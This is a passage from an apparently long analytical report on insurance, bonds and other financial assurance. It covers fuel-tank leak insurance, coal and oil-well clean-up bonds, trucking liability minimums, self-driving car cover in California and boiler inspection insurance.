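| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 49% |

Michigan's annual rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Across about 26,000 facilities, that is some 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, Michigan avoided about $400m of costs.

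Between 1990 and 2003, the share of facilities still in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, so a wave of closures in Michigan does not explain the difference. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. The rest came from stations that eventually closed, because Michigan's owners shut the leak-prone ones sooner. At the stations that stayed open, the number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois.

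The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. The estimate of 3,200 assumes that without the reform, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by the same number of points as Illinois's. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage, the reform prevented about 2,000 leaks, or about 1,600 if Michigan is compared with Indiana. In both percentage comparisons, Michigan's leak rate was still more than 20% below the rate predicted from the other state's trend.

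Some other doubts remain:

- Only one state changed its policy. The published margins of error allow for mistakes in the records but not for other events in Michigan after 1995.
- Privately insured owners had more reason to hide leaks, since a report could raise their premium. Yin and colleagues consider widespread hiding unlikely because of fines of $11,000 a day, soil tests before a sale, and inspections when tanks come out of the ground. They had no direct measure of it.
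- Installation dates were missing for 14% of the tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana. This affects the findings on which stations closed more than the overall leak rates.
- The $400m leaves out harm to health, and it does not deduct what owners spent on new tanks.

The study also cannot separate the effect of higher premiums from the effect of insurers refusing to cover the worst tanks. Both give owners a reason to replace old steel tanks, but an owner who is refused cover cannot pay more to keep using an old tank.

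A companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), argues that fines after a leak do not deter small firms that are judgment-proof, and that firms ignore safety mandates because regulators cannot monitor everyone. Inspection figures in the Michigan study support the second point. Indiana had six full-time field inspectors and checked only 10% to 20% of its tanks a year. An insurer that asks for a tank's age and construction before quoting a price gets information about every customer, though it may never visit the site.

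Tanks suit this kind of pricing unusually well. Unlike insurers of reactors and rockets, tank insurers cover many similar units, see enough leaks to learn from the claims, and can predict much of the risk from a few recorded facts.

By 2007, nine more states, including Texas and Florida, had closed their funds to new claims. Yin and colleagues asked other researchers to repeat the comparison in those states, and said the case for reform would be compelling if the results held up.

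### Flat fees or risk-based premiums

State funds have advantages for victims. Almost every owner takes part, including those whose tanks no private insurer would accept. The fund can also start paying for a clean-up without first deciding which of two insurers covered the tank when the leak began. Starting sooner limits the damage, because a leak spreads until someone stops it. In the early to mid-1990s, cleaning up a small leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000, but a large one could force a town to abandon its wells.

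But the commitment to pay quickly weakens a fund's rules. Although funds required owners to meet federal technical standards, an EPA official told Yin and colleagues that administrators sometimes paid owners who broke them. Owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and withholding it would have left the pollution in the ground. A private insurer can act before a leak by charging more for a neglected tank or declining to renew the owner's policy.

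Flat fees also put a fund's solvency at risk, because its income depends on fuel sales and doesn't rise when more tanks leak and its costs go up. The fee also does nothing to discourage leaks. A 2007 survey cited by Yin and colleagues found eight state funds insolvent, with $2bn of outstanding liabilities. An insolvent fund cannot pay quickly, and quick payment is one of the main reasons for having a fund.

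Private insurance, by contrast, rewards care, but owners can lose their cover on as little as 10 days' notice, and a change of retroactive date can leave a leak uninsured. Michigan's fall in leaks is good evidence on prevention, but it does not show how many clean-ups there went unpaid or were delayed because an insurer refused a claim or a policy lapsed.

A state could replace flat fees with risk-based pricing without switching to private insurers. Its fund could keep accepting every tank but charge more for old, single-walled ones, using facts that owners already have to record. Yin and colleagues recommend that funds adopt risk-based pricing. Their study cannot confirm that it would work as well in a public fund, because Michigan changed the price and the provider at the same time. Legislators might also come under pressure to keep fees low for small stations.

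Washington state subsidizes private tank insurance by selling insurers reinsurance at below-market prices, and they must pass the discount on to tank owners. The subsidy makes cover easier to afford, and insurers can still charge by risk. In 2011 Yin and colleagues listed the program's effect on leaks, compared with fully private insurance, as a question for future research.

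## Mines and oil wells: bonds for clean-up

Regulators ask mine and oil well operators for a bond instead of an insurance policy because the clean-up is certain to be needed. Most fuel tanks never leak badly, but every surface mine leaves a pit to fill and every oil well eventually needs plugging. The operator faces its largest clean-up bill after the coal or oil has run out, when the site earns little or nothing.

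### A coal bond from estimate to release

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 makes American coal companies restore the land they dig up. The current rules appear in the eCFR's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*. After the regulator, usually a state agency, approves an application, the company must file a bond before it can receive the permit. The bond must cover the agency's cost of hiring a contractor to finish the restoration if the company defaults. A contractor costs more than the mine's own crew because it must bring in machinery and make a profit.

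The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lists three forms of bond, which a company may combine: a surety bond, a collateral bond backed by assets such as cash, and a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay. The company must also carry accident insurance of at least $300,000 per accident and $500,000 in total.

Suppose a company plans to disturb 300 acres in a dry western state. The costs in this example are invented.

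| Work for the contractor | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the pit and shape the ground | 3m cubic yards × $2 | $6.0m |
| Replace the topsoil | 300 acres × $4,000 | $1.2m |
| Seed and plant | 300 acres × $2,000 | $0.6m |
| Remove buildings and roads | Lump sum | $0.2m |
| Overheads, profit, engineering and contingencies | 25% of the above | $2.0m |
| Bond required | | $10.0m |

The agency returns the bond in three stages, after inspecting the land each time.

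| Stage | What the company must have done | Released | Still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Filled and graded the land and controlled its drainage | $6.0m (60%) | $4.0m |
| Phase II | Established plants and kept excess sediment out of streams | $3.25m | $0.75m |
| Phase III | Met every remaining requirement and completed the waiting period | $0.75m | Nil |

After Phase II the agency must keep enough to pay a contractor to replant, which here is $750,000 ($600,000 plus 25%). The waiting period lasts ten years where rainfall averages 26 inches a year or less, and five years elsewhere. It starts after the last major seeding or fertilising, so if the company seeds the land in 2032, it cannot recover the last $750,000 before 2042.

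Releasing the bond in stages gives the company a reason to restore land promptly. It also means a low initial estimate can leave the agency without enough money for decades. The agency must raise the bond if the expected cost rises, but a struggling company may be unable to pay. According to EHS Daily Advisor, federal mining officials acknowledged that it could be hard to make such a company provide more money without driving it out of business or into bankruptcy.

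### How a surety protects itself

Before writing a bond, a surety studies the company's accounts, mining plan and record with regulators. The company, and often its parent or its owners personally, then signs an indemnity agreement promising to repay the surety for any claims it pays. If the surety still has doubts, it takes collateral or declines the business. The premium is low, often 1% to 3% of the bond amount a year, because the surety expects almost no losses.

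At a premium of 1.5%, the $10m bond in the example costs $150,000 a year. Suppose coal prices fall and the surety demands 50% collateral, as the indemnity agreement allows. The company must find $5m at once. If its capital costs 10% a year, the yearly cost of the bond rises to as much as $650,000. The collateral protects the surety, but it ties up cash that the company may need to stay in business.

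A coal surety has less freedom to withdraw than a fuel tank insurer, which can end its cover after 60 days. Federal rules bar the surety from cancelling a bond on land the mining company has already disturbed, and let it cancel cover for undisturbed land only with the agency's consent. The surety can still refuse to write new bonds, and then the company cannot mine new land. Stopping expansion protects the public from a larger clean-up bill, but also cuts off the income that would have paid for the existing one.

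Sureties can fail too. If one does, the agency gives the mining company up to 90 days to replace the bond, and a company that cannot do so must stop extracting coal. By 2017, sureties guaranteed about $8bn of coal restoration, or 76% of the national total, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute that favours a move away from coal. It cited GAO's doubts about whether sureties could meet their obligations in a sharper downturn. Spreading its bonds across several coal companies gives a surety little protection, because one fall in demand can ruin several of them together.

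### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

A coal company could avoid sureties by self-bonding. Under the federal rules, it needed at least five years in business and had to pass a financial test. One version of the test required a tangible net worth of at least $10m, liabilities of no more than 2.5 times net worth, and current assets of at least 1.2 times current liabilities. Self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of the company's tangible net worth in the United States. GAO compared coal with other mining, onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that federal rules allowed self-bonding only for surface coal mines.

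Three of the largest American coal companies then filed for bankruptcy within nine months: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Together they had more than $2bn of self-bonds, which were promises with no bank, surety or collateral behind them.

In May 2015 Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer passed the financial test and gave it 90 days to replace $411m of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the deadline. The state settled for a priority claim of $61m, about 15% of the amount promised, and later accepted $75m from Arch against $486m of self-bonds. A financial test relies on past accounts, so a regulator may not discover that a company has failed it until the company can no longer buy a bond.

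Wyoming did not have to use these claims because the mines were still worth running and kept operating through the bankruptcies. If they had closed, the state would have had about 15 cents for each dollar of self-bonded clean-up work. Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with third-party bonds when they emerged from bankruptcy, and the company that took over Alpha's Wyoming mines also replaced the self-bonds there.

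The federal rules did not change, and Part 800 still allowed self-bonds in July 2026. In 2016 the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement, which oversees the state agencies, advised them to stop accepting new self-bonds and began work on a stricter rule. It withdrew the advice in 2017, after a change of administration, and never issued the rule. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) asked Congress to consider abolishing self-bonds, and the Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed. Wyoming tightened its own test for self-bonds in 2019 and began to rely on credit ratings.

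By 2017, self-bonds had shrunk to $1.2bn of the roughly $10.2bn in coal guarantees, according to GAO figures reported by Occupational Health & Safety (2018). The landowners' group WORC argued in a report that this was the time to end them, because other bonds were fairly cheap and the companies still using self-bonds had good credit ratings (Climate Home News, *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*). The industry denied that self-bonds threatened public funds. WORC has the better argument, since a company with good credit saves only a modest premium by self-bonding, while the public bears a large loss if the company's credit collapses.

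### State bond pools

Federal rules also let a state replace full bonds with a pool. Each company posts a smaller bond and pays into a common fund, which must have enough money to restore any site in default. A pool makes it cheaper to open a mine and spreads the cost of failures across the industry, as the reactor owners' scheme does. Unlike that scheme, which collects money after an accident, a mining pool must collect it beforehand, from companies that may be shrinking.

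West Virginia capped its site bonds at $5,000 an acre and taxed coal at 27.9 cents a ton to fund a pool for clean-up costs the bonds didn't cover. The 300-acre mine in the example would have posted $1.5m at most, and if the company defaulted, the pool would have had to cover the other $8.5m. Raising that much would take the tax on about 30m tons of coal. In 2020 the state told a court that the sites of one failed company, ERP Environmental Fund, could overwhelm the pool.

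Polluted water makes the shortfalls worse. Some old mines release acidic water that needs treatment indefinitely, and a fee designed to pay for earthmoving and planting will not cover that treatment. Pennsylvania's pool could not meet such costs, and in 2001 the state began moving its mines to bonds based on the full cost of restoration. Like the state tank funds that relied on fuel taxes, coal pools lose income when the industry declines, at the same time as more companies default.

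### Oil and gas bonds against the cost of plugging

An abandoned well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater, so its operator has to seal it with cement. If no solvent owner remains, the well is orphaned and the state usually has to plug it. In 2021, Congress set aside $4.7bn for orphaned wells and their sites.

Bonds have paid for little of this work. In Texas, money from bankrupt companies' bonds covered less than 16% of what the state spent on plugging wells in the 2015 financial year, according to *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environment Texas. The state plugged 1,700 wells in 2019 but still had more than 6,000 orphaned wells. Cowan's *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (2026) reports that the state's bill for plugging and cleaning up orphaned wells had reached a record $202m by May 2026. Cowan attributes the rise to more orphaned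 wells, deeper wells and higher costs.

New Mexico's State Land Office used to accept a bond of $10,000 to $25,000 for what could be hundreds of wells, although plugging a single well tends to cost at least $100,000. In September 2026 it raised the minimum to $150,000 and required larger bonds from companies that have failed to deal with spills or other violations. The change was the first in 40 years, according to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026). Oil and gas associations say the office lacks the authority to make the change, and the office has asked a court to rule that it has that authority.

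Even the new minimum bond may not cover the cost of plugging one difficult well. State legislative analysts estimated in 2025 that plugging 1,400 identified wells could cost New Mexico between $700m and $1.6bn, or $500,000 to $1.1m per well.

### The federal onshore rule

The Bureau of Land Management regulates drilling on federal land. A company must post a bond before it disturbs the surface. In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum bond for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000, and the minimum for all of a company's leases in one state from $25,000 to $500,000. It also abolished bonds that covered a company's leases nationwide.

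The Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), a rule proposed on 24 June, would restore the old minimums. At the end of the 2024 financial year, the bureau had 32,758 leases and about 91,000 wells capable of production, an average of 2.8 wells per lease. The table compares both sets of minimums with the cost of plugging at $100,000 a well, though shallow wells can cost much less.

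| What the bond covers | Plugging cost | Old minimum, now proposed again | 2024 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average lease | $280,000 | $10,000 (4%) | $150,000 (54%) |
| 100 wells in one state | $10m | $25,000 (0.25%) | $500,000 (5%) |

The 2024 rule greatly improved cover for single leases, but much less so for companies with many wells, because each extra well under a statewide bond adds to the clean-up cost without raising the minimum bond.

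BLM argues that high minimums tie up capital and discourage production. Operators had told it that many small firms might be unable to get bonds for the 2024 amounts, because sureties wanted substantial collateral and high premiums. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, repeated this concern in its notice about the proposal. In TWS (2026), conservation groups led by The Wilderness Society strongly opposed the change and asked the bureau to keep the 2024 reforms. Comments closed on 24 August, and the 2024 minimums apply until the bureau issues a final rule.

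The bureau concedes that smaller bonds could weaken operators' incentive to restore their sites. It plans to rely on reviewing each bond at least every five years, and more often for riskier operators. It can then demand more money and deny new leases to any company that refuses. Alpha's bankruptcy suggests that such demands may come too late. A company with ageing wells and falling income may be unable to raise a larger bond, and if it is winding down, it has little use for new leases. Requiring the bond before drilling avoids this problem because the company still wants the regulator's permission to drill.

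### The federal offshore rule

Offshore wells and platforms cost far more to remove. Estimates for all active facilities in federal waters range from $35bn to $41bn, according to Mondaq's *Move To Cut Red Tape For Offshore Oil And Gas Industry* (2026). The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) requires a basic bond from every leaseholder and can demand supplemental cover from those it considers financially weak.

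A rule that took effect in June 2024 would have required another $6.9bn of supplemental cover, phased in over three years. The Interior Department announced in May 2025 that it would revise the rule, and by March 2026 BOEM had still not made the new demands. BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance* (2026), a proposed rule of 9 March, would make these changes:

| Question | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
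|---|---|---|
| What credit rating exempts a company? | BBB−, the lowest investment grade | BB−, a speculative grade |
| Does a previous owner's credit count? | No | Yes |
| Which removal cost estimate sets the amount? | One with a 70% chance of being enough | One with a 50% chance of being enough |
| Must a company post a bond to suspend a demand while it appeals? | Yes | No |

Both versions also exempt a company whose proved reserves are worth at least three times the cost of removal. BOEM expects its changes to reduce the required cover by about $6.2bn, nearly all of what the 2024 rule would have added. Industry groups and several states have sued over that rule, but the case is on hold, according to the National Law Review's *BOEM Proposes Amendments to Its 2024 Offshore Financial Assurance Rule* (2026).

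The main argument for the proposal is that previous owners can be made to pay for clean-up. A company that sells an offshore lease remains liable for the clean-up obligations that built up while it owned the lease, so the government can pursue it if the buyer fails. Many sellers are much larger than the buyers, which makes them a valuable source of money. IPAA (2026), the trade association for independent producers, and its partners argue that this liability already protected taxpayers from almost all removal costs.

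But that protection has gaps. A previous owner is not liable for a platform that a later owner built, and it may be financially weaker by the time the work is due. Regulators who let one speculative-grade company vouch for another are relying on companies to stay financially strong for decades, as coal regulators did when they accepted self-bonds. The proposal would be safer if it gave credit only for the part of the work each previous owner is legally bound to pay for.

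### What happened when Texas required bonds

Texas allows a direct test of the operators' complaint that bonds drive out small firms. Before 2001, an operator could avoid obtaining a bond by paying a fee of 3% of the bond's value or by pledging personal property. An operator who paid the fee had no surety checking its finances or record. A 2001 law raised the fee to 12.5%, ended the use of personal property and set the fee to end in September 2004, according to a bill analysis from the Texas Legislature. For a $25,000 bond, the fee rose from $750 to $3,125.

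State legislators warned that the change would force out independent businesses, reduce the working capital of those that remained and cause operators to plug marginal wells too early. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to find out what happened. From March 2002, the requirement took effect for each operator when its licence came up for renewal, according to his *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. He could therefore compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms whose renewals fell later. This comparison helps separate the effect of the bond requirement from that of oil price changes, which would affect both groups at once.

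He also compared large firms with small ones. A large company already had assets to lose, so a bond should hardly have changed its behaviour. A small firm that could escape its clean-up costs through bankruptcy now had to persuade a surety to back it. Premiums reflected an operator's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

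The working-paper version estimated that about 5% of firms left the industry when the requirement began to apply to them. Most were small, and they were more likely than other firms to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of firms that stayed, oil production fell by about 4%, while the largest producers' output did not change. Environmental outcomes among small firms improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

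The legislators were therefore right that some firms would leave and that small operators would produce less. But most of the oil was still extracted, by cleaner companies. As Shavell's theory of the judgment-proof problem predicts, some of the firms that left had been viable only because others would pay for their damage.

The study covers only one state and one change in the law, and the operators' records include only the pollution and abandoned wells that regulators found. It cannot fully separate the effect of operators having their own money at stake from the effect of sureties turning away the worst applicants. Texas let an operator cover up to ten wells with a $25,000 bond, so the study also does not show that much larger bonds would have the same results.

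Texas's bonds changed behaviour even though they were far too small to pay for the clean-up. A modest bond may therefore give a regulator much of the safety benefit, provided that a surety properly examines each applicant. To avoid paying for orphaned wells, however, the regulator needs a bond close to the full cost, and the operators' objection is stronger against a bond of that size. Boomhower himself accepts that underwriting costs can push the price of a bond above the expected loss and shut out firms that would otherwise operate profitably.

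BOEM estimates that its proposal would save offshore companies about $484m a year, according to Offshore's *US Interior Department announces ‘rollback’ of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026). That is nearly 8% of the $6.2bn of cover they would no longer need, several times the ordinary rate for a surety premium. Small businesses would have had to provide about $6bn of the cover required by the 2024 rule.

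On land, a small operator that no surety will accept may have to deposit the whole bond in cash. At a 10% cost of capital, a $150,000 deposit costs $15,000 a year. For an average federal lease, with 2.8 wells producing five barrels a day in total, that is about 13% of sales at $65 a barrel, which could be enough to shut the lease down. Plugging the wells at $100,000 each would cost $280,000, more than two years of sales. An operator that cannot afford the deposit is unlikely to have that much when the oil runs out.

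Regulators could let a sound new firm build up its bond with a payment from each barrel it sells, which would ease the burden without reducing the final amount. Wells usually produce most in their early years, so the firm would pay most when it could best afford to. The public would still be exposed to clean-up costs if the firm failed early, so the first instalment would have to be large enough that a surety or the regulator would examine the applicant before drilling began.

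## Dangerous-goods trucks and self-driving cars: cover as a condition of operating authority

A truck can cause its largest loss on any day it is on the road, so a haulier needs full cover from its first trip. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) authorises hauliers that work across state lines. In December 2025, about 456,000 for-hire freight companies had to file proof of cover with it (FMCSA, 2026). Because it has so many companies to supervise, the agency relies on standard policy wording and on insurers telling it when cover ends.

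### The amount depends on the cargo

The federal rules are in Part 387 of Title 49. eCFR's *Minimum Levels of Financial Responsibility for Motor Carriers* gave these amounts in August 2026:

| Vehicle and cargo | Minimum cover |
|---|---|
| Ordinary goods, in a fleet with no vehicle over 10,000 pounds | $300,000 |
| Ordinary goods, in heavier trucks | $750,000 |
| Oil, hazardous waste and most other hazardous materials, in heavier trucks | $1m |
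| The most dangerous goods, such as bulk explosives, bulk toxic gas and large radioactive loads | $5m |
| Buses with up to 15 seats | $1.5m |
| Larger buses | $5m |

The amounts for ordinary goods apply only to companies that carry other people's property. A supermarket that moves groceries in its own trucks has no federal minimum, but it would need $1m of cover to carry heating oil across a state line. Neither a haulier's safety record nor its route affects the amount.

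FMCSA may not issue a haulier's operating certificate until it accepts proof of cover. The insurer files a certificate of insurance online, and the haulier keeps the policy endorsement at its main office, where the public can ask to see it. Trucks from Mexico and Canada must carry a copy, and border officials must turn back any truck without one.

Several insurers can share the required cover in layers. In an example from FMCSA guidance that J. J. Keller reproduces, one insurer covers the first $1m of a $5m requirement, a second the next $1m, and a third the remaining $3m.

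A haulier can insure itself if it satisfies FMCSA about its net worth, its arrangements for paying claims and its safety programme. The agency must reject any applicant with a safety rating below "satisfactory". If a self-insured haulier's rating later falls below that level, its permission to self-insure expires automatically after 30 days, and it must find an insurer even though the lower rating has made it harder to insure.

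### One claim under the MCS-90 endorsement

Every policy that a haulier uses as proof of cover must include a clause called the MCS-90. FMCSA's *Endorsement for Motor Carrier Policies of Insurance for Public Liability* (2024) gives the wording. Under this clause, the insurer promises to pay any final court judgment against the haulier for negligence in using its vehicles, up to the amount written on the form. The insurer must pay even if the haulier is bankrupt or has broken the policy's terms. If the insurer refuses, the victim can sue it directly.

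*How Federal Filings and the MCS-90 Impact a Motor Carrier's Exposure*, a guide by the insurance broker RPS, gives the example of a crash involving a sixteenth truck that the policy does not cover. Suppose the haulier listed fifteen trucks on its $1m policy and forgot to add this one. Its MCS-90 is for the $750,000 minimum. The driver negligently hits a motorist, who wins a $1.2m judgment.

| | If the truck was on the policy | If it was not |
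|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays the motorist | $1m | $750,000 |
| Haulier owes the motorist | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| Haulier owes the insurer | Nothing | $750,000 |
| Haulier owes in total | $200,000 | $1.2m |

The endorsement guarantees the motorist $750,000 but does not protect the haulier, which must repay the insurer in full. If the haulier has only $100,000, the motorist can collect at most $850,000 and may have to compete with the insurer for the haulier's $100,000. The insurer then bears most of the loss from a truck it never knew about and earned no premium on, so it has a reason to check how many trucks a customer actually runs. RPS notes that insurers do not often pursue repayment, but that victims' lawyers increasingly invoke the endorsement.

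The MCS-90 excludes the haulier's employees, so the truck's driver could not claim under it. It also excludes the cargo, though it covers the cost of cleaning up a spill. The limit applies separately to each accident, so a crash in March does not reduce the money available for one in June.

### Two notices before cover ends

To cancel the MCS-90, an insurer must give the haulier 35 days' notice, counted from the day it sends the letter. It must also give the regulator, FMCSA, 30 days' notice, counted from the day the agency receives it. A fuel tank's insurer does not have to notify the tank's regulator.

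Suppose an insurer writes to a haulier on 1 September 2026 to cancel its policy, and FMCSA receives its notice on 10 September. The haulier's notice period ends on 6 October and FMCSA's on 10 October. Cancellation under the endorsement requires both notices, so the insurer remains liable to the public until 10 October. If it doesn't notify FMCSA, it stays liable indefinitely. A replacement policy ends the old insurer's liability for later accidents as soon as the new cover begins.

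Under Part 387, a haulier's certificate remains in force only while FMCSA holds valid proof of cover. If the haulier in the example has filed no replacement by 10 October, it can no longer lawfully carry freight between states. If it knowingly continues, it faces a civil penalty, and each day counts as a separate offence. But it could still run its trucks illegally, and anyone they hit after that date would have no insurer to pursue.

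Part 387 sets out a more detailed suspension procedure for freight brokers, the firms that match cargo with hauliers. A broker needs a $75,000 bond or trust fund to cover its unpaid bills. Under rules in effect since January 2026, the surety or trustee must tell FMCSA within two business days about a payment that takes the balance below that sum. FMCSA then warns the broker, which has seven business days to restore the money or show that the report was wrong. If the broker does not respond, FMCSA suspends its authority. A surety that breaks these rules cannot provide proof for any broker for three years. A haulier's suspension, by contrast, depends mainly on its insurer's cancellation notice.

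### What inflation has done to the minimum

Congress chose the $750,000 figure in 1980. It took full effect on 1 January 1985 and has not changed since. FMCSA last amended the table of amounts in July 2026, when *General Technical, Organizational, Conforming, and Correcting Amendments* (2026) only removed a redundant phrase.

FMCSA calculated that the $750,000 minimum for ordinary freight would have been about $2.2m in 2024 if it had risen with core inflation, which excludes food and energy, since 1985. Today's $750,000 therefore buys what about $257,000 bought in 1985. Medical costs, which make up much of a serious injury claim, have risen faster. If the minimums had kept pace with them, they would be $3.7m for ordinary freight and $24.8m for the most dangerous cargoes.

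Campaigners often quote higher figures than FMCSA because they count from 1980. García (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois*, used medical inflation to put the 2025 equivalent of $750,000 at $5.8m. The earlier starting year explains most of the difference from FMCSA's figure.

The original amount was also lower than some experts wanted. In 1979 a national commission on transport policy recommended at least $1m, or enough to give insurers a financial reason to supervise hauliers through periodic inspections at their premises. It also recommended updating the amount regularly.

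### Rare crashes, large losses

FMCSA lacks the information it needs to choose a new insurance minimum. In 2014 it invited comments on a possible increase and received almost 2,200, but it withdrew the idea in 2017 because nobody had supplied enough data on costs and benefits. Many settlements are confidential, and the agency still cannot tell how often claims exceed hauliers' policy limits or what more cover would cost. The agency told Congress this year that these gaps limit its ability to assess the minimums thoroughly, according to Overdrive's *Liability insurance hike?* (2026).

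The studies it does have appear to disagree:

- The Transportation Department's Volpe Center estimated in 2013 that under 1% of truck and bus crashes cause losses above the minimums.
- The American Trucking Associations, using data from two large insurers, found that 0.73% of claims exceeded $1m and 0.31% exceeded $2m.
- The Trucking Alliance, a group that includes some of the largest hauliers, examined 8,692 settlements from 2005 to 2011. If every company had carried only $750,000 of cover, 42% of the money would have been uninsured.

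All three can be right, because a few crashes account for much of the cost. Suppose 990 claims average $40,000 and ten cost $4m each. Only 1% of claims exceed $750,000, but about 41% of the total cost is above that limit. Opponents of an increase tend to cite the share of claims, while supporters cite the share of dollars. The share of dollars matters more here, because the people who need high limits are those with the worst injuries.

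Jury awards are a weaker guide. FreightWaves' *FMCSA spotlights trucking's multi-million dollar insurance gap* pointed out that $750,000 is less than 1.5% of the median "nuclear" verdict of $51m in 2024. But that median covers only exceptionally large awards, against companies in every industry, including drinks makers and film studios, so it does not represent the usual award for a truck crash, even a fatal one.

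### The small hauliers' objection

Representative Jesús García of Illinois introduced a bill on 9 April 2026 to raise the minimum insurance for carriers of ordinary freight to $5m. Truck News' *Bill aims to lift minimum insurance requirement for carriers to $5 million* reported that the bill would also index the amount to inflation. In May García drafted the same increase as an amendment to a larger bill, with an adjustment for medical inflation every five years. His bills of 2019, 2021 and 2024 all failed, and the minimum was still $750,000 in August.

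The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small hauliers, argues that premiums would rise sharply and force many of its members out of business. It also warns that some would cut maintenance to save money, making crashes more likely. In Land Line's *Bill targets 566% surge in trucking insurance minimums*, Representative Mike Collins of Georgia objected that many of these businesses are not worth $5m themselves. About 91% of trucking companies have fewer than ten trucks, according to Streetsblog USA's *Chuy García* (2026).

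The judgment-proof problem, which Collins has described, strengthens the case for compulsory cover. The objection about price is more serious, although nobody has good figures for it. Average premiums rose from 7.4 cents a mile in 2015 to 10.2 cents in 2024, or from $7,400 to $10,200 a year for a truck that covers 100,000 miles. A $1m minimum would probably cost the industry little, because more than 93% of heavy-truck policies in the insurers' 2013 data already had at least that limit. Only 10.5% had a limit above $1m, so a $5m minimum would affect most hauliers.

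The Trucking Alliance favours $2.9m, followed by adjustments for medical inflation. Its members would gain if small competitors left the market, but a remark by Brett Sant of Knight-Swift, a member haulier, weakens the safety case for any increase. In FreightWaves' *Trucking Alliance's safety agenda 3*, he described an insurer with 15% to 20% of the market whose customers average two trucks or fewer, and said such an insurer does not assess each customer's risk in depth.

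If truck insurers do not examine applicants the way the sureties behind Texas's oil-well bonds did, a higher minimum would still pay victims more and might price out some bad operators, but it would do little to reward careful small firms. Raising the minimum to about $2.2m would restore the value Congress intended and disrupt the industry less than raising it to $5m. FMCSA could also require insurers to report claims above the limit, which would provide the data it lacked in 2017.

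### California's $5m condition for self-driving cars

California applies a similar condition to self-driving cars. Under section 38750 of its Vehicle Code, a manufacturer must obtain $5m of insurance, a surety bond for that amount or proof of self-insurance before it tests a car on public roads, and must give evidence of this to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. To put cars into regular service, it must also certify that it will maintain the $5m. A company that fits its own driving system to another maker's car counts as the manufacturer, so the duty can fall on the technology's developer.

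Every manufacturer must have the same $5m of cover, however many cars it runs. That works out to $1m per car for a company with five test cars and $5,000 per car for one with 1,000 robotaxis.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Press reports later put her settlement with Cruise at $8m to $12m, more than the cover required for the whole fleet. General Motors could afford the difference, but a start-up might not have been able to.

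The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service about three weeks after the accident. It cited a risk to the public and misleading information from Cruise about the cars' safety. Neither reason concerned insurance. An operator's cover can remain valid when its permit is no longer justified, so a regulator needs a separate power to stop unsafe operators.

California's condition covers injury, death and property damage on the road, but not other harm from the same technology, such as a leak of passengers' recordings.

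In April 2025 the DMV published draft rules that would open its permits to heavy self-driving vehicles. A driverless truck that carries freight for hire between states also needs cover under Part 387, which makes no exception for vehicles without a driver. But the MCS-90 endorsement applies only to judgments against the haulier for negligence. If a court blamed a crash on defective software and held only the developer liable, the victim could not use the endorsement to make the haulier's insurer pay.

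## Whether insurers' inspections reduce harm

A haulier's insurer may never inspect the trucks it covers, but boiler insurers have sent engineers to inspect their customers' equipment since the mid-nineteenth century. Several American states rely on those engineers to enforce their boiler laws. Boilers are therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether insurers' inspections prevent accidents.

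### Steam boilers

In Britain, boiler inspection came before boiler insurance. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association that examined boilers but paid nothing if one burst. According to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (c. 1916), a new company began selling inspection and insurance together in 1859.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination of inspection and insurance to the United States in 1866. According to the company's *The history of HSB*, its founders reasoned that inspections would make boilers safer, and that insurance would both encourage owners to have their boilers inspected and guarantee the quality of the inspections. They had little competition from the government. According to Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* in 1869, most states had some system for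 inspecting boilers on land, but it achieved almost nothing.

Hartford's inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers during one February in the company's early years, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. They made only 84 internal examinations, which can reveal corrosion that an external check would miss. At the company's early rates, a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year. By about 1916, boiler insurers spent roughly half their premium income on inspection. Fitch warned that cutting this spending would risk a much larger rise in claims.

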